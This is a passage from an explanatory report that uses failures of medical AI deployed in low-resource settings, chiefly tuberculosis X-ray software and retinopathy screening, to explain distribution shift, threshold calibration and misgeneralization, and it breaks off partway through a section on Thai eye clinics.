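# Failures of deployed AI in low-resource health, farming and teaching as evidence on misgeneralization

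## The systems, the settings and the records of their failures

Misgeneralization occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour is right on the cases it learned from but wrong on new ones. Clinics, farms and schools in poorer countries are an obvious place to look for it, because many of the systems on offer there learned from data gathered elsewhere. These are low-resource settings, meaning they are short of specialists, equipment, connectivity or digital data. Researchers have measured how badly some of the systems failed there. Others have worked well, and any inference from the failures has to account for these successes.

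These cases are particularly relevant to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Engineers have known for decades that a system can lose its skill in new conditions. Alignment researchers worry more about goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong purpose. It is not obvious in advance whether a given field failure is of that kind.

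### How a model learns, and what a test measures

These systems learn from examples rather than following rules that people wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual method, deep learning. A model is a network of simple processing units, and whenever it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. To build a model that screens for eye disease, developers collect thousands of photographs of retinas, each with an expert's verdict, and repeat the adjustment until the model's outputs mostly match the verdicts. Nobody gives the model a definition of a damaged blood vessel, so its final connection strengths reflect whatever in the photographs helped to predict the verdicts. Language models, which produce text, are trained with the same kind of adjustment on enormous amounts of writing, then trained further with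 human feedback to favor preferred answers.

A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. It includes the habits of the people who labelled the cases. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from heart monitoring. An American definition of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, requires at least six consecutive beats, while a European one requires at least three. A model trained on American labels will miss many cases by the European standard, even though it reproduces the American labels faithfully.

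Developers test a model by scoring it once, at the end, on cases kept out of training. This held-out test catches a model that has only memorized its examples. But the held-out patients usually went to the same hospitals, were photographed with the same cameras and were diagnosed by the same doctors as the patients in the training data. The score therefore describes performance on what Isaksen and colleagues call "unseen patients within the same setting" and gives little information about anyone else.

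*NeuroPlast*, a paper on image classifiers, reports a failure outside low-resource settings. A skin-cancer model trained on a collection of images from Vienna correctly classified 81.7% of images within that collection but 65.2% of images from Barcelona. It detected only 45.2% of melanoma cases in the Vienna collection and 18.6% in the Barcelona images.

Drops of this kind are common, though often smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on external data. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies of medical AI already in clinical use. In the country or city where they were developed, the models averaged 82.9% accuracy, against 77.3% for human practitioners on the same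 cases. Elsewhere the models averaged 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages come from different models doing different jobs, so the nine-point difference between settings is not what any single model would lose by moving. Still, the models outperformed practitioners, which is presumably why a hospital would want them, only in the places where they were developed.

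### The kinds of system

An image classifier takes a photograph or an X-ray and outputs a score, such as 0.83 for tuberculosis. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Lowering it catches more sick people but raises more false alarms. A clinic or vendor can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. A classifier can therefore perform badly in a new place simply because the threshold is wrong there, even though it still ranks sick people above healthy ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

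Other systems use a language model to advise a professional. At Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool named AI Consult automatically analyses what the clinician types into the patient's electronic record and makes suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. The clinician can accept, change or ignore them. The tool therefore affects patients only through the clinician's decisions, and the clinician can reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

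When a farmer asks a chatbot what is eating the maize, or a pupil asks one for help with an equation, no agronomist or teacher sees the answer before the farmer or pupil acts on it. People tend to ask because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake. The chatbot also receives only the details they think to mention.

### Why low-resource settings adopt them

The case for adoption starts with a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which tested the Penda tool. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 3.9 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Indicator overview*. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They hold a three-year diploma and often have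 no senior colleague to consult. The quality of care is also a problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. The Nairobi tool cost four US cents per patient in model fees. Given these problems, a tool that cheap is worth trying even if it is not very good.

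*Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

### How the settings differ from the training data

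*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical-AI studies in which ten high-income countries supplied 71% of the datasets. Chen and colleagues found no study from a low-income country. A system used in a rural clinic is therefore usually subject to a distribution shift, which is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Distribution shifts take several forms with different consequences, and several tend to occur together in low-resource settings.

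Equipment is the most visible difference. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested eye-screening software in public clinics in north India, using a low-cost camera that works without pupil-widening drops. To get usable pictures, they had to seal a room's windows and have each patient sit in the dark for at least two minutes. A clinic without a spare room would have worse pictures to put through the same software.

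The mix of diseases changes too. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* warns that algorithms developed elsewhere may lack information on conditions specific to parts of the region. In the Nairobi trial, 60% of patients came with a fever or an infection. A model whose training text overrepresents patients in wealthy health systems may weigh the possible causes of a fever differently from a clinician who sees patients with malaria.

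Language matters most for chatbots. The vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little or no written presence online, and *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) reports that models consistently do worse in them. Speakers of these languages often have poor internet connections too, and *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) argues that a tool that depends on a distant server therefore adds a second barrier.

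Few health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa keep electronic records, so developers have little local data for training models and, just as important, for testing them. As a result, a clinic may be unable to find out that a model fails there until it is already in use.

Even when a model correctly advises a scan or a specialist, the patient may not be able to reach one. In a later phase of the north Indian study, staff referred 64 people for eye care, and only nine are known to have followed the advice. Five went to facilities that offered no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

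These differences from the training data are a reason to test a system, but they only weakly predict whether it will fail. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape* notes that a heart algorithm from the Mayo Clinic in the United States performed strongly among obstetric patients in Nigeria. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined software that had screened more than 600,000 people. In a random sample of 4,537 of them, it detected 97.0% of severe eye disease and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest.

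### Reading the numbers

The study by Duggal and colleagues can be used to explain most of the terms. They compared three commercial products with human graders on 484 readable eyes of people with diabetes. The graders found diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in 133 of those eyes. The percentages for the best product give the following counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. The product flagged 91 of the 133 diseased eyes, or 68%.
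- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. It left 337 of the 351 other eyes alone, or 96%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. Of 105 flagged eyes, 91 had the disease, or 87%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so it changes from place to place even when the software behaves identically. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of people who have the disease, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). In the Indian sample *p* was 27%. If the same product were used in a population where 5% have the disease, the value would fall from 87% to about 47%, and more than half of the alarms would be false. Plain accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, misleads even more easily. Isaksen and colleagues point out that about 2% of people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,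 so a test that always returns a negative result is 98% accurate even though it detects no cases.

Such figures are worth checking against the raw counts. For the later phase of their study, at a community health centre, Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. But the software found disease in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so the software cannot have caught more than two thirds of the cases. The reported figures fit the counts if the calculation treated healthy eyes as the positives. In that case, the software's sensitivity at the health centre was about 65%, close to its earlier result.

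Even a good measurement of a tool's accuracy doesn't show whether anyone is better off using it. A randomized trial can test this. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then counted the patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. Because the assignment was random, the tool should be the only systematic difference between the groups.

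Education trials usually report effect sizes in standard deviations. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. If the standard deviation is 15 points and pupils with a tutor average 3 points more than those without, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

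### What records a failure leaves

Published records of failures take very different forms. This list puts them in a sensible order of trust, highest first, for judging whether a system helped or harmed and by how much.

1. A randomized trial compares outcomes with and without the system, so it can show an effect and not just a correlation. It is expensive, and rare harms can escape even a large one.
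2. A prospective study fixes its plan and then collects new cases under working conditions, as the north Indian one did. It measures accuracy where the system will be used, usually without a comparison group.
3. A retrospective accuracy study runs the system on stored cases. Unreadable images may have dropped out long before, and no nurse or patient reacts to the result. All six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed were of this type.
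4. Field observation means that researchers watch or interview the people who use the system. It rarely yields a failure rate.
5. A press report can establish that something happened. It seldom establishes how often, or why.

The order changes when the question is why a system failed, which is the question that matters for misgeneralization. A precise null result from a trial can fit several explanations, while an observer who spends an afternoon in a clinic may find that the room was too bright for the camera. The strongest cases have both a record that measures the failure and one that explains it.

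The outcome a study measures can matter as much as its design. Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, cites two studies of the Nairobi tool with different results. The earlier one, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The randomized trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. Both findings may be correct, because the earlier study measured clinicians' errors and the trial measured how patients fared.

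Secondhand accounts of these failures can introduce errors. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes a retinopathy algorithm whose sensitivity was 87% in validation but only 60–80% in northern India. The Indian study compared three products, and 60–80% is the range across them, not a drop in one product's sensitivity. The study reports 87% as the best product's positive predictive value. Where an original study exists, its numbers should replace the commentary's.

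Some failures leave no record. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) observes that low- and middle-income countries remain severely underrepresented in medical AI research while deployment there accelerates, and proposes that health systems routinely log their models' outputs. Until they do, the documented cases will be a skewed sample, drawn mostly from places where a research team was present. These cases can show that a type of failure occurs, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

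Measuring a drop in performance accurately does not establish its cause. The Barcelona images may have lacked the cues that the skin-cancer model used in Vienna. Suleman and colleagues describe a fracture detector that still found 86% of fractures in a group of older patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A new threshold might be enough to fix that. Mirugwe concludes that a sepsis warning system in American hospitals had learned to track doctors' suspicions rather than the patient's physiology. In the north Indian clinics, even a correct referral often led to no treatment. All of these could be reported as AI failures, but each would need a different repair, so the question for every case is what exactly failed to generalize.

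## Distribution shift: tuberculosis X-ray software in new populations

Software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a good first case because researchers have run the same few products on patients in many countries and checked the results against laboratory tests. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. About 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023, and roughly 2.7 million of them went undiagnosed or unreported, according to *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025). X-rays are one of the most sensitive ways to find the disease, but many places with an X-ray machine have nobody trained to read the images.

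### From an X-ray to a referral

Software that checks X-rays for tuberculosis is called computer-aided detection (CAD). It gives each digital X-ray a score, which is higher the more the image resembles tuberculosis. CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores from 0 to 100, and qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, scores from 0 to 1. Health programmes use the score to decide who gets a diagnostic test. They choose a threshold and ask everyone who scores above it for sputum. A laboratory then tests the sputum, usually with Xpert, a rapid test for the bacterium's DNA, or by growing the bacteria.

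Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with the X-ray software qXR, many of them at markets and transport hubs. A score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of tuberculosis. Among people who scored 0.9 or more, 24% had a positive Xpert result, compared with 2.5% of those who scored between 0.4 and 0.59. The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5, which in Uganda gave an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and specificity of 94.8%. Lowering it to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and cut specificity to 83.6%. The sensitivities are uncertain because nobody who scored below 0.1 was asked for sputum, so Sung and colleagues had to assume that 0.1% of them had the disease. If the true share was 0.3%, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold was 65.6%.

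The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes two uses of the software. In triage, people have come to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of risk, and typically 10–20% of them have tuberculosis. In screening, a team X-rays people who did not seek care, and usually under 5% of them have it. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives these figures and adds that screening tends to find earlier disease, so the same threshold may not suit both uses.

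### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a patient's X-ray, and let *y* be 1 if the patient has tuberculosis and 0 if not. P(*x*) describes how often each kind of X-ray occurs in a population, and P(*y*) describes how common the disease is. P(*y* given *x*) is the probability that a person with a particular X-ray has the disease. Multiplying P(*x*) by P(*y* given *x*) gives the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which fully describes the cases a model is given. A distribution shift means that the joint distribution in use differs from the one in training.

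In **covariate shift**, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* given *x*) does not. Former gold miners, for example, often have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from silica dust. Suppose a miners' clinic and a city hospital see different mixes of X-rays, but any given X-ray implies the same risk of tuberculosis in both. A model that had learned the right probability for every possible X-ray would still be right in the clinic, but a real model learns it well only for the kinds of X-ray that were common in training, which may not include those of scarred miners' lungs. A change of X-ray machine can have a similar effect.

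In **prevalence shift**, P(*y*) changes but P(*x* given *y*) does not. The proportion of sick people is different, but the X-rays of sick and healthy people look the same as before. This is roughly what happens when a programme moves its X-ray van from a hospital gate to a market. Sensitivity depends only on the sick and specificity only on the healthy, so neither changes, but the probability that a person with a positive result is sick changes with prevalence.

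**Concept shift** is a change in P(*y* given *x*), the chance of disease given the same image, that prevalence alone cannot explain. A scar at the top of the lung may suggest active tuberculosis in someone who has never had the disease, and an old, healed infection in someone who has. In a subtler example from the Ugandan data, people under 40 and people over 40 tested positive about equally often (0.7% and 0.8%), but 26.0% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, against 9.0% of the younger, probably because older lungs carry more traces of other illness. A raised score was therefore weaker evidence of tuberculosis in an older person. Among women, a 2% chance of a positive test corresponded to a score of 0.52 below the age of 40 and 0.89 from 40 upwards.

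In a case like this, no amount of training can make a model right about both age groups if it receives only the X-ray. It also needs the patient's age. Once age is part of *x*, the concept shift may become a covariate shift, which more data can fix. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of how these products perform in different groups, cites an analysis that combined the software's score with age, sex, HIV status and past tuberculosis. Adding this information raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity.

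### One model at two prevalences

The effect of prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to calculate, for example when a product with 90% sensitivity and 65% specificity is used first where 15% of people have tuberculosis and then where 1% do. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) obtained those accuracy figures for version 7 of CAD4TB in South Africa and Lesotho, in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*. The higher prevalence is close to the 15.3% in a set of mostly symptomatic people from Lusaka whose X-rays Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*. The lower prevalence is about what a community screening programme found in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa.

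| Per 10,000 people X-rayed | 15% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 1,500 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,350 | 90 |
| People without it, flagged | 2,975 | 3,465 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 2.5% |
| Sputum tests per case found | 3.2 | 39.5 |

The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90 / 0.35, or about 2.6, wherever the product is used. Odds of 15 to 85 become about 45 to 100, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 2.6 to 100.

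The model performs no worse in the second column. Whether a positive predictive value of 2.5% matters depends on what people do with a positive result. If a positive result leads to a sputum test, the false positives take up laboratory time. If a hurried clinic starts treatment based on the score alone, 39 of every 40 people it treats will not have the disease. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO requires a confirmatory test before treatment.

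### New versions and old thresholds

A threshold can also stop working when the software is updated, even if the patients stay the same. In KwaZulu-Natal, researchers ran versions 5, 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on the X-rays of the same 9,912 people, 99 of whom had positive sputum. The three versions ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but their scores were distributed differently. To come close to the sensitivity of a senior radiologist, about 81%, the threshold had to be 40 for version 5, 47 for version 6 and 20 for version 7.

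If the programme had kept a threshold of 40 while installing each update as it arrived, version 5 would have sent 27.0% of people for a sputum test and missed 20.2% of the confirmed cases. Version 6 would have sent 45.9% and missed 11.1%. Version 7, the most accurate by a small margin, would have sent 10.3% and missed a third of the cases. Neither the X-rays nor the disease changed, so this is not a distribution shift, but it could easily be mistaken for one in a programme's monthly figures.

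Other products have the same problem. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe an update to a South Korean product, Lunit INSIGHT, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. In a sample of 6,524 X-rays, Nzimande and colleagues found that CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 52 in version 6 and 21 in version 7. Version 7 also performed better on that sample, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83, so a programme would have good reason to upgrade but no simple way to choose the new threshold.

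### Calibrating to a place

WHO asks programmes to calibrate the software by choosing its threshold from local data, after reviewing evaluations in which the same product, at the same threshold, had substantially different sensitivity and specificity in different places. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* lists reasons to expect these differences. People found in the community have milder disease than people who come to a clinic. HIV makes the lung cavities typical of tuberculosis less common. Smoking and other lung diseases vary from place to place.

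Results for one version of one product show the size of the problem. They come from the studies by Nzimande and colleagues and by Scott and colleagues, a comparison of five products in seven countries, and *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021).

| CAD4TB version 7 | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
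|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a cough of two weeks or more, seven countries | 36 | 90% | 73.8% |
| Clinic patients and survey participants, South Africa and Lesotho (Nzimande and colleagues) | 21 | 90% | 65% |
| Community screening, South Africa (Scott and colleagues) | 5 | 90% | 44.9% |
| Community screening, Viet Nam (Codlin and colleagues) | 47 | 95.5% | 45.3% |

A South African community programme would have to set the software's score threshold at 5, rather than the developer's setting of 50, to detect 90% of tuberculosis cases. In Viet Nam, a threshold of 47 detected more than 90%. The Vietnamese participants had a median age of 62 and a third had had tuberculosis before, which would raise their scores. But the studies also selected people for sputum testing in different ways, so differences between the patients don't explain the whole gap between the thresholds.

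In a calibration study, a programme takes an X-ray and a sputum sample from everyone in a representative group, whatever their score. It can then calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and choose the trade-off it can accept. Estimating a sensitivity *s* to within five percentage points requires 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / 0.05² confirmed cases, or 138 for a sensitivity of 90%. Finding 138 cases means testing 6,900 people in a population where 2% have tuberculosis, and 27,600 where 0.5% have it. A programme needs only 276 people if it takes the 138 cases from existing clinic records, but those patients may be sicker than the people it will screen, in which case the threshold will be too high.

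Few programmes that need such software can run a study of that size. Guidance from the Stop TB Partnership, an international group that supports tuberculosis programmes, lists less demanding options, the simplest of which is to choose a threshold once and keep it. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate approach used by a team in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, the team's radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%. The team ran CAD4TB on those 641 X-rays and found that the 224th highest score was 27. It set the first threshold slightly lower, at 25. Within two weeks referrals had reached 37.5%, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28 and, eight months later, to 32. Over the year it screened 14,739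 people and found 633 cases.

This is a sensible way to run a screening programme, but it calibrates for workload rather than accuracy. After the last change, the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The team may have been missing more cases, or it may have moved to streets with fewer of them. People below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the referral figures can't show which explanation is right.

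### When no threshold is good enough

Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms but does not change how the model ranks people. If another threshold would have given acceptable sensitivity and specificity in the new population, the choice of threshold was wrong. If every threshold gives a worse trade-off than before, the scores contain less information about who is sick.

In almost every study, the software does worse on people who have had tuberculosis before. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 6 of CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.87 for people without past tuberculosis and 0.68 for people with it, while version 7 scored 0.89 and 0.76. Both versions also did worse in people over 60. Somwe and colleagues tested a Chinese product, InferRead, at a threshold that found about 90% of cases both in people with past tuberculosis and in people without it. Among people who did not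 currently have tuberculosis, it correctly cleared 45.9% of those with no history of the disease but only 18.9% of those with one. A higher threshold would spare some people with past tuberculosis a needless test, but it would miss more of those whose disease had come back.

This is a capability failure, meaning that the system is less competent on the new cases. At least part of the failure came from the model rather than the X-rays, because version 7 ranked people with past tuberculosis more accurately than version 6 did on the same X-rays. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap a better model could close, since old scars and active disease can look alike to anyone.

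The seven-country comparison shows both kinds of fault. Researchers ran five products on the X-rays of 3,927 adults with a persistent cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. With one threshold for all seven countries, CAD4TB's sensitivity ranged from 80% to 95.5%. Setting a threshold for each country mostly fixed this. CAD4TB then exceeded WHO's minimum for a triage test (90% sensitivity and 70% specificity) in Viet Nam, South Africa and Madagascar, and in nearly every country at least one product met the target or came close. But the threshold was not the main problem in Tanzania, or among people with HIV or past tuberculosis. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity was 47.6% in Tanzania, 46% among people with HIV and 58.2% among people with past tuberculosis.

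If groups differ, a programme could give each its own threshold. Sung and colleagues tried this in Uganda, setting thresholds by age and sex so that everyone sent for a sputum test had at least about a 2% chance of a positive result. Compared with a single threshold with the same specificity (96.1%), this raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%, finding about two more of every hundred people with tuberculosis. The gain only just reached statistical significance, and separate thresholds by age alone did not reliably help. The benefit was small even though the meaning of a score varied strongly with age, because most people with tuberculosis score either well above or well below all the candidate thresholds. The choice of threshold doesn't affect whether they are sent for testing.

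### Half the cases at a clinic for advanced HIV

The most striking failure in this literature comes from the Centro de Referência do Alto Maé, an outpatient clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, for people with advanced HIV. These patients have very few of the immune cells that HIV destroys, or already have a serious illness as a result, and tuberculosis is their leading cause of death. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reviews the clinic's records for the year from October 2023. The clinic used qXR at a threshold of 0.5, the manufacturer's default, which the national tuberculosis programme had adopted until it could calibrate locally.

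Of 487 new patients, 238 had an X-ray with a score. Some of the others did not because the power failed, the X-ray machine could not connect to the software, or no trained technician was present. Clinicians diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of the 238.

| Software result | Patients | Diagnosed with tuberculosis | Confirmed by laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive of tuberculosis (0.5 or more) | 68 | 58 | 13 |
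| Abnormal but not suggestive | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| Normal | 143 | 43 | 8 |

The software flagged 58 of the 116, a sensitivity of 50%, and cleared 112 of the other 122 patients, a specificity of 92%. The software's misses harmed no one, because the clinicians made their decisions without its score. If the clinic had used the score to decide who should get further tests, it would have turned away 43 people whom the software cleared but the clinicians went on to diagnose.

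The figure of 50% depends heavily on what counts as a case. Laboratories confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses. For the others, clinicians relied on symptoms, examination and the X-ray itself. This does not make those diagnoses wrong, since people with advanced HIV often have too few bacteria in their sputum for a test to find. It does pull the estimate in several directions:

- Some of the 116 may not have had tuberculosis. If their X-rays looked clear, the software was right about them and the study counted them as misses, which makes sensitivity look too low.
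- The clinicians looked at the same X-rays as the software. They were presumably readier to diagnose tuberculosis when a picture looked abnormal, which makes the software agree with them more than it should and sensitivity look too high.
- Some patients may have had tuberculosis outside the lungs, which a chest X-ray can easily miss. WHO based its recommendation on laboratory-confirmed disease and says that it may not apply to other forms.

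Counting only confirmed cases gives a sensitivity of 13 out of 24, or 54%. That is close to 50%, but with so few patients the true value could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Chen, Pan and colleagues rightly conclude that the Maputo data do not allow an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but it is hard to think of a plausible correction that would raise sensitivity to 90%.

The threshold of 0.5 accounts for about 15 of the 58 misses. If the clinic had flagged every patient whose X-ray the software rated as abnormal in any way, a threshold near 0.1, it would have caught 73 of the 116 (63%), and specificity would have fallen to 82%. The software rated the other 43 patients' X-rays normal, with an average score of 0.07 for that group. Ruano Camps and colleagues recommend an urgent review of the threshold for people with HIV. A lower threshold would help somewhat, but recalibration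 alone could not have made the software a safe way to rule out tuberculosis.

The clinic's high rate of disease does not explain the result either, because the factor by which a normal reading changes the odds of disease does not depend on prevalence. In Maputo, a normal reading was 0.45 times as common among patients with tuberculosis as among those without, so it roughly halved the odds. In Uganda, a score below 0.1 divided the odds by about eight, or by three on the pessimistic assumption about untested people. The two studies used different versions of qXR and different definitions of a case, which may account for part of the gap. But the pattern is what one would expect if a clear X-ray were weaker evidence against tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV, which would be a concept shift in the terms used above.

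It is unclear from the records whether the model was also at fault. The 43 patients with normal readings could include people who did not have tuberculosis, people whose disease left no mark on the X-ray, and people with visible signs that the software scored too low. Only the last group would be the model's errors. An expert would have to read the 43 X-rays to tell these groups apart, and the records contain no such reading. A person with advanced HIV and tuberculosis can have an entirely normal X-ray, so more training data from clinics like this one might improve the scores only a little. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that WHO recommends testing both sputum and urine from the start for these patients, whatever an X-ray might show.

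### Against human readers

The software's performance should also be compared with that of the clinicians it replaces. Codlin and colleagues tested 12 products and two clinicians, one expert and one less experienced, on 1,032 X-rays from a Vietnamese screening programme. The expert found 95.5% of the confirmed cases and correctly cleared 42.2% of the other people (the specificity). With thresholds set to find the same share of cases, six products did about as well as the expert, and qXR's specificity was slightly higher, at 48.7%. Three products significantly outperformed the less experienced clinician. Five were significantly worse than both clinicians, and one of these had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. A buyer who knew only that "AI" could match an expert could therefore have chosen a product that performed much worse.

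WHO compared three of the better products with human readers in several settings and found little difference. In 2021 it conditionally recommended, on low-certainty evidence, that programmes may use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over (WHO, 2021). In 2025, after an independent evaluation, WHO named six products that met its standards.

Software that matches experts can still be inaccurate in some places, since experts struggle with some of the same X-rays. In KwaZulu-Natal the radiologist missed 19 of the 99 confirmed cases. At about the same sensitivity, the radiologist raised fewer false alarms than version 7 of CAD4TB, with a specificity of 66.9% against 56.6%. But in a rural district the usual alternative to the software is a clinician with no training in reading X-rays, or no reading at all.

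A tool that misses WHO's target can still be worth using. Scott and colleagues, whose South African results were among the weakest for CAD4TB, estimated the cost of finding one case and starting treatment. Giving everyone an Xpert test cost $4,698 per case. Testing only people the software flagged cost between $2,207 and $3,745, depending on the threshold, but the share of cases found fell from 65% to between 40% and 59%. A programme that uses the software this way will find fewer cases unless it spends the savings on screening more people, in which case it may find more.

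To choose a threshold well, a programme needs to know how many people with tuberculosis it is missing, and most programmes do not test enough people below the threshold to find out. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe a large project in the Philippines that considered raising its qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68. The estimated share of sputum tests saved rose from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed rose from 4.4% to 10.0%. These figures are estimates because most people with low scores had never given a sample. Programmes learn of false alarms within days, when the sputum test comes back negative, but they send home people with tuberculosis who score low and record their X-rays as normal.

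## Visible and silent breakdown: eye and cervical screening

When tuberculosis software misses a case, it returns a low score that looks just like a correct one. Software that examines photographs of the cervix has also failed silently. Software that grades photographs of the retina can fail visibly, because it often returns no result when a photograph is poor, and the nurse knows at once that something is wrong. The best-known example is eye screening in Thailand.

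### No answer, or a wrong one

A capability failure, the loss of competence on new cases, is visible if the system returns no answer and silent if it returns a wrong answer in the usual form.

An image classifier fails silently unless its developers add a safeguard. Its last step usually turns raw scores z₁, …, zₖ, one for each possible answer, into shares that add up to 1, using the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). If the possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", with no option for "not an eye", a photograph of a thumb still gets a share for each, and one of them may be 0.95.

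An image-quality gate supplies the missing answer. It is typically a second model trained on images that people had marked as readable or unreadable. It gives each new image a quality score, and the developers choose a cutoff. Images above the cutoff go on to the disease model. For the rest, the nurse sees "ungradable". The system then has a coverage, which is the share of images that pass, and an error rate on those images. A stricter cutoff usually lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage. A study that tests the software only on readable images measures the error rate but not the coverage.

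### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy went through a study of that sort before it reached Thai clinics. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) ran it on stored, gradable photographs from the national screening programme. It detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders detected 74%.

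Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed a specialist the images that looked normal, in batches that could cover several weeks. The specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which the new software was meant to give in ten minutes.

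Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses. Many nurses could tell that an eye was abnormal but could not grade the damage, and they hoped to learn from the software. Doctors dismissed some nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and these nurses also hoped the software would back them up.

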